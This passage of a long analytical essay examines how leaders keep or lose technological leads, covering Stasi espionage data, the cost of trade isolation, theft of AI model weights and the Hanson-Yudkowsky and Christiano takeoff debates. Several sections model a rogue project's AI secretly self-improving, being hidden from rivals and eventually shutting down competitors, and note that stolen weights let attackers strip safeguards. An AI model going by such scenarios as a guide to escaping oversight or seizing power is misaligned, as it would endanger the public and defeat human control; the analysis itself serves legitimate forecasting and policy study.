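- They looked at what happened after productive informants stopped reporting, which probably often had nothing to do with the Stasi's plans, as when an informant retired or lost a job.
- They checked whether the same information appeared to help 18 other developed countries catch up with West Germany. The Stasi did not share its information with them, so it should not have.

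The first two tests gave larger effects than the simple comparison, though the differences could be due to chance. In the third test, none of the 18 countries showed a significant benefit. Together, the three tests make a fairly strong case that espionage raised East German productivity.

The published study estimates that the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War without espionage. That means espionage raised East German productivity relative to West Germany's by about 15% (American Economic Association, *Stealing trade secrets*, 2020). Productivity in the average East German industry grew by 1.5% a year, and at that rate a 15% gain would take about nine years. It would take longer at the slower rate East Germany would have managed without espionage.

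Even so, East Germany remained far behind. In the working paper's data, West German productivity was about 3.1 times East Germany's in 1972 and 2.9 times in 1989. Combined with the published estimate, these figures imply that without the twenty years of theft, the ratio would have risen slowly to about 3.3 instead of falling. The 2017 version put the effect at less than half the published size, so we can be more confident that espionage helped than about how much it helped.

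### Which stolen information helped

A few items produced most of the gains. The Stasi graded many items for quality and gave only 2.8% of them its top grade. The top-graded items had by far the largest effect on productivity, while those graded average, about two thirds of the total, had no measurable effect. Oddly, items with low grades also seemed to help, so the grades or the estimates must be unreliable in places. But the number of stolen documents is clearly a poor guide to how much time a follower has saved.

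The gains were also largest in industries where East Germany was already close to the West German level. In the quarter of cases with the smallest gap, a given amount of information narrowed the gap about 12 times as much as in the quarter with the largest gap, where the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Under Nelson-Phelps copying, we would expect the opposite, because followers that are further behind have more to copy. The result fits better with Cohen and Levinthal's idea of absorptive capacity, since engineers who can almost build something themselves can make good use of a stolen plan.

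About two thirds of the matched items concerned computers and electronics. West Germany's lead in that industry still widened, with its productivity rising from 4.8 times the East German level in 1972 to 5.2 times in 1989. The working paper estimates that it would have reached 6.6 times without espionage.

### When theft replaces research

Espionage also reduced East Germany's own research, at least as measured by patents. East German industries that received one standard deviation more stolen information (a typical amount of variation) later applied for about 0.16 fewer patents per million euros of output. This is about half the East German average, though the estimate is imprecise.

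This can cancel the benefit of a steady flow. In the table above, the spy ring eventually cuts the lag from 7 months to 4.7. If the follower responds by halving its own research, from half the leader's speed to a quarter, the lag goes back to 7 months and the follower depends more on its spies. In a *Science* article quoted by OODA Loop, Meyersson describes espionage as a way to keep up but "not a strategy to become a world leader."

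The East German optics company Carl Zeiss Jena never managed to mass-produce a one-megabit memory chip, despite a great deal of stolen help. In November 1986, its head asked the Stasi for documents and samples. During 1988, informants delivered manufacturing information, a sample chip and the production technology. Zeiss presented its first chips that September, about two years after Japanese companies had begun mass production. The historian Kristie Macrakis calls East Germany's computing effort a fiasco and argues that easy access to secrets had discouraged investment in research.

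A follower today might use stolen information better than East Germany did. *The benefits of industrial espionage*, a summary by the Barcelona School of Economics, points out that East Germany had a planned economy and faced a broad trade embargo, and that spying has changed since. Companies facing competition may have more reason to use a stolen design and to keep doing their own research. But an embargo leaves a follower with fewer legal ways to learn, which makes theft more valuable. For both reasons, the 13.3% estimate doesn't transfer directly to other countries.

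### Thefts that nobody knows about

Famous cases exaggerate the benefit of a typical theft because failures attract less attention than successes. People remember the theft of atomic bomb secrets because the Soviet Union succeeded in building the bomb. But stolen technology often led the Soviet Union to technical dead ends, according to the American blog Lawyers, Guns & Money.

Successful thefts can also stay hidden. Wellerstein notes that wartime security at Los Alamos caught no spies. Historians identified a fourth spy there, Oscar Seborer, only in 2019. An estimate that includes only known thefts will therefore understate the total a rival has stolen, even if it overstates the average value of each theft.

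Kao and Tadepalli collected 164 publicly known attempts at economic espionage against American firms, of which 126 succeeded. They acknowledge that undetected cases may be very different. After a successful theft, the victim's revenue and research spending fell by about 40% within five years. Firms that thieves targeted unsuccessfully showed no such decline, which suggests that the thefts caused it, though the evidence is stronger for revenue than for research.

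Theft may therefore help a follower catch up by slowing the leader as well as speeding up the follower. But the data don't show how much the followers gained. American exports in the targeted industries fell by about 40% over ten years, but there is no sign that China's share of the world market rose as a result.

The Stasi's database largely avoids this selection problem because the thieves themselves recorded what they took, whether it was valuable or worthless. But it covers only one country, which had an unusually large spying operation.

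### Stealing an AI model

An AI company's most valuable file is probably the weights of its best model, the numbers that training produces. A rival that stole them could run the model immediately, without paying to train it, if it had enough suitable chips. It could remove the model's safeguards and adapt it to other uses. It could also distil the model without limit, because the developer could not cut off its access.

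A rival that stole a model's weights would have an exact copy, whereas Tupolev's engineers needed about two years to copy the B-29. But the rival would learn less from the weights about how to build a model than the engineers learned about building a bomber by taking one apart. It would still lack the training data, the training code, the record of failed experiments and the staff who know how to build the next model.

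The initial gain depends on which model the rival steals. If the rival's best model is six months behind the leader's best public model, stealing the public one saves up to six months. If the leader also has a private model that is three months further ahead, stealing the private one saves up to nine.

How quickly the gain fades depends mainly on chips. In Epoch AI's 2025 sample of AI supercomputers, China had about a fifth as much computing power as the United States. A rival with a fifth of the leader's chips could run a fifth as many AI researchers and a fifth as many experiments. Under Greenblatt's formula for software progress, the rival would then advance at a fifth of the leader's speed, even with an identical model. If it copied nothing else, after a year it would again be almost ten months behind.

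A stolen model would also speed up the rival's research. By Lifland and colleagues' figures, the speedup would be about 42% if the rival's own AI were six months behind. The speedup would grow as AI took over more of the research, and the rival might eventually need little besides data and chips.

Repeated thefts would reduce the lead much more than a single theft. If a rival worked at a fifth of the leader's speed but stole the leader's best model every six months, it would never be more than about five months behind. To keep a longer lead, the leader would have to stop most of these thefts.

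### How secure the leading AI companies are

In a 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND defined five levels of security. The second level protects against most opportunistic attacks by professionals, and the fifth protects against top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND concluded that no company could yet reach the fifth level, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

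Public assessments from 2025 suggest that a determined state could probably have stolen a leading model that year, though they don't show that one did. *AI 2027*, published that April, put its fictional leading company at RAND's second security level in early 2026, which it considered typical of a fast-growing technology firm. The same month, the consultancy Gladstone AI argued that the leading American laboratories and data centres were vulnerable to Chinese espionage. In May, Anthropic introduced stricter protection for its most capable model, aimed mainly at criminals and other non-state attackers, and said that this standard did not cover state programmes that specifically targeted the company. The companies may have improved their security since.

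Known cases add only a little information. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google engineer of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and the systems that run them. Such secrets could help a rival build similar chips and systems, which it couldn't learn to do from a model's weights. The American accusations against six Chinese companies in September 2026 concerned distillation, which doesn't require stolen weights. But the lack of a public accusation of weight theft is weak evidence that none has occurred, since the victim may not know.

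If a rival stole a model and released something built on it, outsiders might see the rival improve suddenly, then fall further behind again over the next year or two. If its lag behind the leader shrank and stayed small, that would point to repeated theft or to faster research by the rival. A rival that used the stolen model only for its own research might show no sudden improvement.

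## Counting the cost of isolation

A leader worried about copying and theft could stop selling abroad, stop publishing and keep foreign engineers out of its laboratories. But the contacts that help followers learn also benefit the leader, which buys parts it can't make well, earns money from foreign customers and learns from foreign research. Forethought expects that if the American government blocked foreign sales of AI, American output would fall, although the American share of future world output might rise. To judge whether isolation would be worthwhile, we need to know how much the leader would give up.

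### A formula for the income lost

Economists call doing without trade autarky. Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2012), in *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?*, showed that a large family of trade models gives the same answer for how much real income a country would lose by moving to autarky:

income lost = 1 − (home share of spending)^(1/trade elasticity)

The home share is the fraction of spending that goes to domestic goods. The trade elasticity measures how readily buyers switch between domestic and foreign goods. If the elasticity is 5 and foreign goods become 1% more expensive, spending on them falls by about 5% relative to spending on domestic goods.

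We can derive the formula by following a country as its imports gradually become too expensive to buy. Suppose 10% of its spending goes on imports. If they become 1% more expensive, real income falls by about 0.1%. Buyers also switch to domestic goods, and with an elasticity of 5, the share of spending on those goods (the home share) rises by about 0.5%, from 90% to 90.45%. Each 1% rise in the home share therefore costs about 0.2% of income, and this ratio stays the same until the country stops importing. Raising the home share from 90% to 100% costs about 2% of income.

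| Home share of spending | Loss, elasticity 2 | Loss, elasticity 5 | Loss, elasticity 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| 50% | 29% | 13% | 7% |
| 5% | 78% | 45% | 26% |

The last row could describe an AI project that buys chips, electricity and almost everything else from outside. Large countries are closer to the first row because most of their suppliers are at home. *The US Gains from Trade* (Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare, 2018) puts the American home share at 92% and the loss at 1.7%. It uses an elasticity of 5, the median in a review of published estimates. Belgium, which spends more than 30% on imports, would lose 7.7%.

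### Inputs that have no substitute

The formula assumes that the last imports are as easy to replace as the first. This is unlikely, because a country that has to cut its imports will give up the easily replaced ones first. A factory can soon find another supplier of cardboard boxes, but there may be no replacement for a chemical that only one foreign company makes. Losing $1 million of that chemical could stop a production line worth $100 million.

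An average elasticity can hide this problem. Suppose a country always spends half its income on clothing and half on machinery, and makes 90% of each at home. If the elasticity is 9 for clothing and 1 for machinery, the formula gives a loss of 2.1% using the average of 5. Accounting for each elasticity separately gives a total loss of 5.7%, nearly all of it from machinery.

Imported inputs also affect the price of domestic goods that contain them. For the United States in 2008, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare report a loss of 1.8% in a model with one industry, 4.4% with many industries, and 8.3% when those industries also buy inputs from each other. Even 8.3% could be far too low for a country that depends on one type of machine, such as those that print the most advanced chips.

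### What happened when countries stopped or started trading

In December 1807, the United States banned its ships from sailing to foreign ports, hoping to make Britain stop interfering with them. Irwin (2005), in *The Welfare Cost of Autarky*, used monthly prices to estimate the embargo's cost. Because exports could not leave the country, the prices of cotton, flour, tobacco and rice fell by about 27% on average, while import prices rose by about a third. At those prices, the imports of 1807 would have cost $113 million, but the exports and shipping services that had paid for them would have earned only $66 million. Irwin subtracted about $14 million from this $47 million gap, mainly for customs revenue on the imports that still arrived and for the savings when producers and consumers switched to other goods. The remaining $33 million was about 5% of national income, with a range of 4.2%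 to 5.5%.

Imports had equaled about 12.5% of national income. With an elasticity of 5, the formula gives a cost of about 2.6% for ending all trade. The embargo cost almost twice as much, even though some trade continued.

The embargo also lasted only 14 months. New England's representatives had voted 19 to 15 to impose it, but in February 1809 they voted 28 to 1 against keeping it. A national loss of 5% can mean a much larger loss for a region that depends on trade, so a leader's own exporters may end its isolation before it has time to work.

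Japan did the opposite, opening to trade in the late 1850s after more than 200 years of near isolation. Bernhofen and Brown (2005), in *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade*, valued the goods Japan traded between 1868 and 1875 at the prices of 1851 to 1853, before it opened. At those prices, Japan's imports were worth more than its exports, by at most 8% or 9% of its output. This is an upper limit because it assumes Japan could produce more silk and tea for export without its costs rising.

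The most severe and most recent of these cases is the blockade of the Gaza Strip, which Israel and Egypt imposed in 2007 after Hamas took control there. Israel eased its restrictions substantially in 2010. Etkes and Zimring (2014), in *When trade stops*, compared Gaza with the West Bank, where prices and consumption had followed similar trends before the blockade. By 2009, Gaza's exports had almost stopped and its non-energy imports had fallen by about three quarters. The average household lost the equivalent of 14% to 27% of its earlier spending. The formula predicts a loss of at most 10.1%, even when it allows for imported inputs, but a version that gives each industry its own elasticity predicts 24.3%.

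Output per worker in Gaza fell by 20% overall, but by 37% in manufacturing and less than 1% in services. Etkes and Zimring take this as a sign that labour can't easily replace imported inputs. A furniture workshop with no wood, for example, gains little from hiring another carpenter.

Three weeks of fighting in the winter of 2008–09 also disrupted Gaza's economy, though Etkes and Zimring found no lasting effect on output or prices. The cost of a longer blockade is harder to estimate, because firms would have had more time to adapt, but the machines they had imported earlier would have worn out.

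### Estimates for large economies today

No large modern economy has cut itself off completely, so estimates of the cost have to come from models, and they differ widely. Boehm, Levchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Models, New Gains from Trade?*, estimate that American income is 28.3% higher with trade than it would be without it. The standard formula gives 10.5% with the same tariff data. By these estimates, ending trade would reduce American income by about 22% and 9.5%, respectively.

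The two results differ because economists usually estimate the trade elasticity from how trade responds to tariffs. Trade takes seven to ten years to adjust fully, as firms gradually enter or leave foreign markets. Boehm and colleagues argue that this long-run response makes imports look easier to replace than they are. Their lower figure is also well above Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare's 1.7%, mostly because they use a lower elasticity. Economists' estimates differ by more than a factor of ten, so no precise estimate of what isolation would cost the United States is reliable.

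Splitting the world into rival technology blocs would be less drastic, because each country could still trade within its own bloc. Researchers at the International Monetary Fund have estimated the cost of technological fragmentation at around 5% of output for many countries. In a 2022 working paper for the World Trade Organization, Carlos Góes and Eddy Bekkers found losses of up to 12% in some regions. Poorer regions lost the most because they would pick up fewer ideas from trade with richer ones. When Góes and Bekkers left out the spread of ideas, the losses were much smaller. In a model like theirs, decoupling can widen a lead because it hurts the followers more than the leader.

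### Losing other people's ideas

Japan's history also suggests that ideas matter more than goods in the long run. Bernhofen and Brown chose years before Japan had imported much foreign technology, so their 8% to 9% leaves out the effect of that technology. They cite growth rates of 0.15% to 0.4% a year for the isolated economy and 1.5% a year for the late nineteenth century, when Japan was importing technology and investing heavily. After about eight years, an economy growing at 1.5% would be more than 9% ahead of even one growing at 0.4%. Japan also replaced its government and rewrote its laws in this period, so isolation was probably not the only reason for the earlier slow growth.

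The First World War is a cleaner test of what happens when researchers lose access to foreign ideas. Journals arrived late or not at all, and after the war Allied scientists boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues until 1926, according to a summary on LSE's business blog. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) compares scientists in fields that had relied on the best research from the other side with those in fields that had relied on research from home. American biochemists, for example, had depended heavily on German work, while American biologists had depended more on American work. After 1914, the biochemists' paper output fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'.

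Citations to the other side's recent research fell by about 85%, probably because scientists didn't know about it. If they had been refusing to cite the enemy out of political hostility, citations to its pre-war research would probably have fallen as sharply, but they did not. The results also held when Iaria and colleagues excluded chemists, who were the most involved in making weapons.

The best foreign research mattered most. Scientists who had relied on the top 1% of papers suffered at least twice the decline of those who had relied on the top 3%. The affected scientists also introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents, so the damage extended to technology. Isolation matters even for a leading country. German scientists had won more than 40% of the pre-war Nobel prizes in physics and chemistry, but scientists in other countries had won more than half.

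The populations that Kremer compared went without each other's ideas for far longer. The Old World was as isolated as Tasmania but still developed more advanced technology, because a region loses least from isolation when most of the world's inventors live there.

Tasmania, which had only a few thousand people, may even have lost technology. Archaeologists have found that its people stopped making bone tools and eating fish more than 3,000 years ago. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in 2004 that small populations forget difficult skills because most learners do worse than the expert they copy. If each learner has a one in 1,000 chance of surpassing the expert, at least one of 4,000 learners almost certainly will. With only 400 learners, the chance that anyone does is about a third, so the best available skill tends to decline.

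Other researchers dispute that Tasmania shows this. Dwight Read replied in 2006 that hunter-gatherers' tools depend more on their environment than on the size of their population, so a simple set of tools may have been enough. Tasmanians may have given up fish because seals and other game provided more fat. And if some Australian tools spread only after the sea had cut Tasmania off, Tasmanians never had them. Isolation would still have held them back, but by making them miss inventions rather than forget them. The case for missed inventions is stronger and more relevant to a modern leader, which can write down most of its knowledge.

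### Why isolated projects rarely outgrow the world

Suppose a leader does 40% of the world's research, everyone can use all of it, and growth is proportional to the research an actor can use. If the leader stops exchanging research with the rest of the world, its growth falls to 40% of the earlier rate, while growth elsewhere falls only to 60%. If growth instead rises with the square root of research, the figures are 63% and 77%. Either way, the leader grows more slowly than the others. Isolation would give it a growth advantage only if it did more than half of the world's research, much as a bloc needs more than half of world output to benefit from isolating itself.

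The leader also loses customers who pay for its research. Suppose it sells $100 billion a year, half of it abroad, while a rival sells $50 billion, and both spend a fifth of their sales on research. If the leader withdraws from foreign markets and the rival wins all its customers there, the leader's research budget falls from $20 billion to $10 billion, and the rival's rises from $10 billion to $20 billion. Forethought warns that American AI companies could lose business to Chinese ones in this way.

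The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bomb in secret and years before anyone else, but it only looks like a counterexample. It tried to let no knowledge out while drawing on the whole American economy and parts of others. It spent about $2 billion, employed more than 100,000 people at its peak and had companies such as DuPont build and run its plants. It borrowed some 14,000 tons of silver from the US Treasury to wind its electromagnets. Much of its uranium came from the Belgian Congo, and many of its leading scientists had fled Europe. It needed no customers because the government paid for everything.

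Venice did something similar with glass. In 1291 it moved its glassmakers to the island of Murano, and it later threatened to punish those who left. But it sold their glass all over Europe. In the 1660s, France lured some of the Venetian mirror makers to Paris. Selling a product while keeping its method secret works best when customers can't work out the method from the product.

An AI company could copy this approach by keeping its best model for its own use while still buying chips and reading other people's research. It would give up the income from selling that model, but followers couldn't distil it. For most leaders this would cost far less than autarky, although it wouldn't stop spies or departing staff.

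### How long a leader needs to break even

If isolation reduces a leader's output relative to everyone else's, the leader has to grow faster afterwards to get back to where it was. With continuous compounding,

break-even time = ln(relative loss)/growth advantage

Here the relative loss is the factor by which the leader's output falls compared with everyone else's. If the leader's relative output falls to a third of its earlier level and the leader then grows 10 percentage points a month faster than the others, it recovers its old relative position after ln(3)/0.10, or about 11 months.

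| Relative output after isolation | 1 point a month faster | 5 points a month | 10 points a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 months | 1 month | 2 weeks |
| 80% | 22 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| Half | 69 months | 14 months | 7 months |
| A third | 110 months | 22 months | 11 months |

Even the slowest of these growth advantages is very large by today's standards. The world economy grows by about 3% a year. If the leader's advantage were 10 percentage points a year instead of 10 percentage points a month, recovering from the threefold loss would take 11 years.

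The threefold loss is an illustration from Forethought. It is much larger than the losses in the natural experiments, though those countries didn't depend on anything as complex as the modern chip industry. Forethought also imagines that a sudden split would cut every country's output to a third, which would leave the leader's relative position unchanged. If the rest of the world's output fell only by half, the leader's relative loss would be a factor of 1.5, and it would break even in four months.

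Forethought thinks gradual decoupling is more plausible than a sudden break. The leader would replace foreign suppliers one at a time, so its output would grow more slowly but never fall. Or it might threaten to leave in order to negotiate better terms, and so avoid most of the cost. But followers would keep learning from the leader in the meantime, and the threat works only if they believe the leader could bear the losses.

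Isolation doesn't speed up the leader's research, so the growth advantage it creates can be no larger than what followers used to gain by copying. Suppose a follower has half the leader's level of technology and does research at half the leader's speed. It keeps pace through log-gap copying, with a diffusion rate δ of 7.1% a month, which adds about 4.9 percentage points a month to its growth. If isolation stopped all copying without slowing the leader's research, and output rose in proportion to technology, the leader would need about 22 months to recover from a threefold loss.

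Stopping only half of the copying might never be enough. With δ cut in half, the ratio between leader and follower would eventually settle at 4 instead of 2. The leader's relative position would at most double, which can't make up for a threefold loss. Halving the copying would, however, make up for a 5% loss in about two months.

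## Testing whether one project or country could outgrow the world

Isolation pays off only if the leader then grows much faster than everyone else. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about whether an AI project could do this in a series of blog posts in late 2008, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky expected a local takeoff, meaning rapid growth confined to one project, while Hanson expected a global one, in which the whole economy speeds up.

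### The 2008 debate

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which improves its tools, uses the better tools to improve them again, and keeps the results to itself until it can dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers in roughly this way. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson thought this happened because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He added that economies usually have dozens of factors improving one another, which nearly always produces steady exponential growth, with rare jumps to a faster rate.

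Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had not changed his team's brains. Human knowledge had grown exponentially or faster even though the brains producing it stayed the same, whereas an AI could improve its own ability to invent. He compared this to using the interest on a bond to buy more bonds, which makes total earnings grow exponentially, while spending the interest makes them grow in a straight line. Reinvesting in a process that is already exponential should make it grow faster still. Yudkowsky thought a self-improving AI would either stall or take off, because steady growth would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate.

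He argued separately that the takeoff would be local because AI researchers in 2008 used incompatible designs, which made an improvement to one system of little use to another. Hanson answered that new technologies usually start out in many forms and then settle on a few standards, after which sharing gets easier.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about speed. Hanson understood Yudkowsky to mean that an AI could go from unimportant to ruling the world in about a week. Hanson estimated that this would take 60 doublings of its capability, or one every 2.8 hours. Yudkowsky said that it might take years to reach the critical point, and that a two-year takeoff would support his argument just as well. At that pace, the 60 doublings would come about 12 days apart. Hanson pointed out that if others noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought a project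 could keep its secret for two years.

Yudkowsky's argument therefore holds only if improvements compound strongly and rivals cannot use them in time. Hanson challenges the first condition with his point about growth and the second with his point about standards. If he is right only about standards, AI could still transform the world very quickly, but no single project would outgrow it.

### Conditions for a local or a global takeoff

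Five years later, Yudkowsky listed the conditions he associated with extremely local and extremely global takeoffs. The last column compares his main conditions with AI in late 2026.

| Condition | Extremely local | Extremely global | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI designs | Too different to share improvements | Similar enough to trade them freely | Similar |
| Publication | Leaders keep most research secret | Researchers publish or sell their results | Leaders publish less than they used to |
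| Leading projects | Few | Many | Few |
| Source of improvements | Mostly the AI's own work | Mostly the rest of the world | Mixed |
| Best use of a discovery | Exploit it privately | Sell it to many others | Companies sell most of their models |
| Size of leads | A late jump in ability turns seven days into a gulf | Small throughout | Months |

In the local case, the leader's AI also stays a single coordinated system as it spreads to more computers, and it eventually can shut down or restrict its competitors. In the global case, large AIs have to split into parts with their own goals. Yudkowsky illustrated the incentive to sell with the novelist Stephen King, who earns far more by selling a book to hundreds of thousands of readers than he would gain by keeping it to himself.

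Yudkowsky still leaned towards a local takeoff, mainly because he expected the returns to self-improvement to be large enough to outweigh the other conditions. But he had moved towards Hanson's view because open-source chess programs had improved faster once their developers shared algorithms, and because he respected Hanson's argument about standards. He also thought the outcome might be close enough for policy to decide it, for example by giving one project much more money and computing power than its rivals.

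Today, similar designs and commercial sales favour a global takeoff, while secrecy and the small number of leading companies favour a local one. These conditions could change quickly, since a company can stop selling its best model much sooner than a rival can build a chip factory.

### Hanson's later objections

*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a later version of Hanson's case, from his book about an economy of brain emulations (software copies of human brains). Hanson wrote that a small team could take over the world within months only if it found a very powerful set of innovations in AI design and kept them secret for long enough. Its AI would then have to become better than the rest of the world combined at innovating, stealing, or some mixture of the two.

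Hanson gave 15 reasons to doubt this. He argued that in 60 years of AI research, a system's overall design had made only a modest difference to its performance, and that algorithms seemed to improve mainly because hardware did. He also argued that humans had beaten other primates mainly by sharing culture, which could take off suddenly at some threshold without a large difference in brains. He denied that most research progress comes from a few geniuses, or that intelligence is vastly more productive in research than in other work. A reader complained that the works Hanson cites support him much less strongly than his wording suggests, and Muehlhauser agreed.

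A year after the book came out, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most of today's leading AI models. This suggests that Hanson underrated how much a new design can matter. But OpenAI used the transformer in its first GPT model in 2018, so even an idea this important did not give Google a lasting lead. Google might have gained more by keeping the design secret, though researchers who left could have taken it with them.

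### Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff

The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued for gradual change in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*. He predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Growth would therefore reach about 19% a year well before it reached 100%. His main reason was that before anyone builds an AI that transforms the economy, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that is already very valuable. Companies would invest heavily in it, so a small project with a sudden breakthrough would have to compete in a world that already used powerful AI.

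Christiano also rejected the comparison with chimpanzees. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for their ability to do science, so easy improvements in that ability could go unrealized for a long time. AI developers are always looking for useful abilities, so they are less likely to miss such a large gain.

In a 2021 discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky replied that output might not show the intermediate stages. Regulation and slow institutions could stop AI from building more houses or approving more drugs but do much less to stop it from improving itself. A small improvement can also turn an ability from nearly worthless to transformative if it crosses a threshold.

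Christiano and Yudkowsky found one prediction on which they differed. Christiano gave about an 8% chance that an AI would be good enough for a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky, though only by a factor of about two. But two companies reaching the standard in the same month doesn't look like a local takeoff.

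The gradual takeoff that Christiano predicts would give followers more warning, but it could still leave them far behind. As growth speeds up, the same lag in months means a larger ratio between the leader's output and theirs.

### How the predictions have held up

Neither kind of takeoff has shown up in world output yet, but Hanson and Yudkowsky also made many smaller predictions, and we can check some of them.

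Yudkowsky was better at predicting what kind of AI would work. Hanson admired Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense facts into a database by hand. Yudkowsky thought no amount of computing power would make Cyc dangerous, because there was nothing intelligent in it to scale up. The leading AI systems now learn from data. Hanson also thought brain emulations would probably arrive before human-level AI, but they are now far behind. Today's leading models are general, which fits Yudkowsky's doubt that AI would consist of many narrow specialists. He thought a system able to replace a human biology researcher would need abilities that also suited it to other jobs.

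Hanson was better than Yudkowsky at predicting how AI would spread. Most developers have settled on similar designs, and followers often reproduce new methods within months. Yudkowsky had expected each AI to relearn things from data because trading internal knowledge between systems would be too hard. Distillation works much like this, since the student model relearns from the teacher's answers. He was largely right about the mechanism, but relearning was easy enough for improvements to spread anyway.

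Hardware also mattered more than Yudkowsky's view suggested. He suspected that a mind roughly comparable to a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or even 1996. Companies train today's best models on many thousands of far more powerful chips. This has made a breakthrough by a small, obscure project much less likely, though it doesn't refute his claim, which was about what a well-designed program could do.

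The evidence is mixed on whether AI needs to inherit human knowledge, as Hanson thought. Language models learn from trillions of words of mostly human text, which supports him. Google's DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero in 2017, and it supports Yudkowsky. It learned the board game Go without any human games and beat versions that had used them. But Go has simple, fixed rules, and DeepMind's later program for the video game StarCraft II started by imitating human players.

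Yudkowsky also described in advance what would count against him. He said it would be a hit against him "to some degree" if programmers pushed an AI smoothly up to average human ability while it did little to improve itself, though he thought this unlikely. Progress up to about 2025 looked much like that scenario. He ruled out AI then rising smoothly past the smartest humans and never taking off. Whether AI will do so is still an open question, especially since METR tentatively attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI.

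Overall, the evidence favours Yudkowsky's view of the nature of AI and Hanson's view of whether progress stays local. Hanson's view matters more for judging leads, but the evidence for it comes from a period when people did most of the research.

### Outgrowing the world through size

A country might also outgrow the rest simply by being larger. Tom Davidson's essay for Forethought starts from the idea that advanced AI and robots could do mental and physical work. Their output could then pay for more AI and robots, which would produce more output. He notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

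Suppose an economy's growth rate is proportional to its output Y, so that an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Output then rises by kY² a year, where k is a constant. This means that 1/Y falls by k every year, so after t years it equals 1/Y₀ − kt, where Y₀ is the starting output. Turning this upside down gives Davidson's equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Now take two economies of 60 and 40 that share nothing. 1/Y falls at the same speed in both, so the difference between the two values stays at 1/40 − 1/60 = 1/120. When the first economy's output grows without limit, its 1/Y reaches zero. The second economy's 1/Y is then 1/120, so its output has only reached 120. The table sets k so that the two economies initially grow by 3% and 2% a year.

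| Years elapsed | Leader | Follower | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

No real economy can become infinite, so to outgrow the world, the leader must pull far enough ahead before it reaches physical limits. Whether it can depends heavily on β, the strength of self-reinforcement, which Davidson's equation sets to 1. Estimates of the returns to AI software research imply a median β of about 0.17, though the value for a whole economy could be quite different. The next table varies β and keeps the starting sizes the same.

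| β | Follower's output when the leader has 99% of the total | Follower's growth by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 119 | 3-fold |
| 0.5 | 961 | 24-fold |
| 0.17 | about 9 million | about 230,000-fold |

With a β of 0.17, growth might well stop before the leader came close to 99% of world output. To outgrow the world through size, a leader would therefore need strong acceleration as well as a head start.

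### Trade and self-sufficiency

Davidson's first objection is that other countries can trade with each other and grow as a bloc, so accelerating growth helps a leader pull ahead only if it has more than half of world output. If the United States started with 25 of the world's 100 units of output and a bloc of all other countries had 75, American output would reach only 37.5 units by the time the bloc's output approached infinity.

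Davidson suggests that a country leading in AI could still reach a majority of world output by repeating Britain's eightfold rise. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would have about 70% of the total, and the same increase would give China two thirds. But Britain's share rose only from about 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900, so its rise is weak evidence that one country could produce more than all the others combined.

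An alliance would have an easier start. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5% of world output. That is barely enough to outgrow the rest of the world, and without Australia the share would be only 49%. Even with Australia, the equation implies that everyone else could grow about fiftyfold before the alliance left them behind.

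The next objection is that no country can make everything it needs. Davidson is unconvinced because a leader might accept a short loss of output in return for lasting dominance. But in his equation smaller economies grow more slowly, so if isolation cut everyone's output to a third, the leader's runaway growth would arrive after 100 years instead of 33. The leader must also avoid losing much more than the others. If it produces 60 and the other economy produces 40, it loses its majority if its output falls by more than a third while the other's stays the same.

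### Copying and the risk of later splits

Copying is Davidson's main doubt, and adding it to the example shows why. When the leader's level is 1.5 times the follower's, its growth rate from its own research is also 1.5 times as high. Suppose output moves with technology and the follower benefits from log-gap copying at rate δ. The leader then pulls further ahead only if its growth rate exceeds about 1.2δ.

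If δ is 4% a year, the leader's output has to double at least every 14 years. If δ is 7.1% a month, which would fit a seven-month lag in AI if the follower did research half as fast as the leader, output has to double at least every eight months. Factories probably take longer to copy than AI methods, so the true threshold may lie between the two. This range is so wide that we can learn very little from the size of the two economies alone.

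A government that wanted to slow copying would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales. Suppose an American company can earn $10 million by selling a robot from which foreign manufacturers would learn something worth $30 million. The sale makes sense for the company, even though it reduces America's future share of the world economy. Davidson thinks the most likely candidate to block such sales is an alliance that extends today's export controls on AI chips to shut out authoritarian countries. A small group that seized power and used obedient AI to run the government might also block them.

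His last objection is that a split sets a precedent. If 51 of 100 equal actors can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Actors who foresee this may refuse to join the first split. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold an alliance together, and that a national government can stop its own regions from leaving. The second reply doesn't apply to an alliance. In the alliance above, the United States would have 25 of the 50.5 points, so if it grew slightly faster than its allies, it could leave them behind too.

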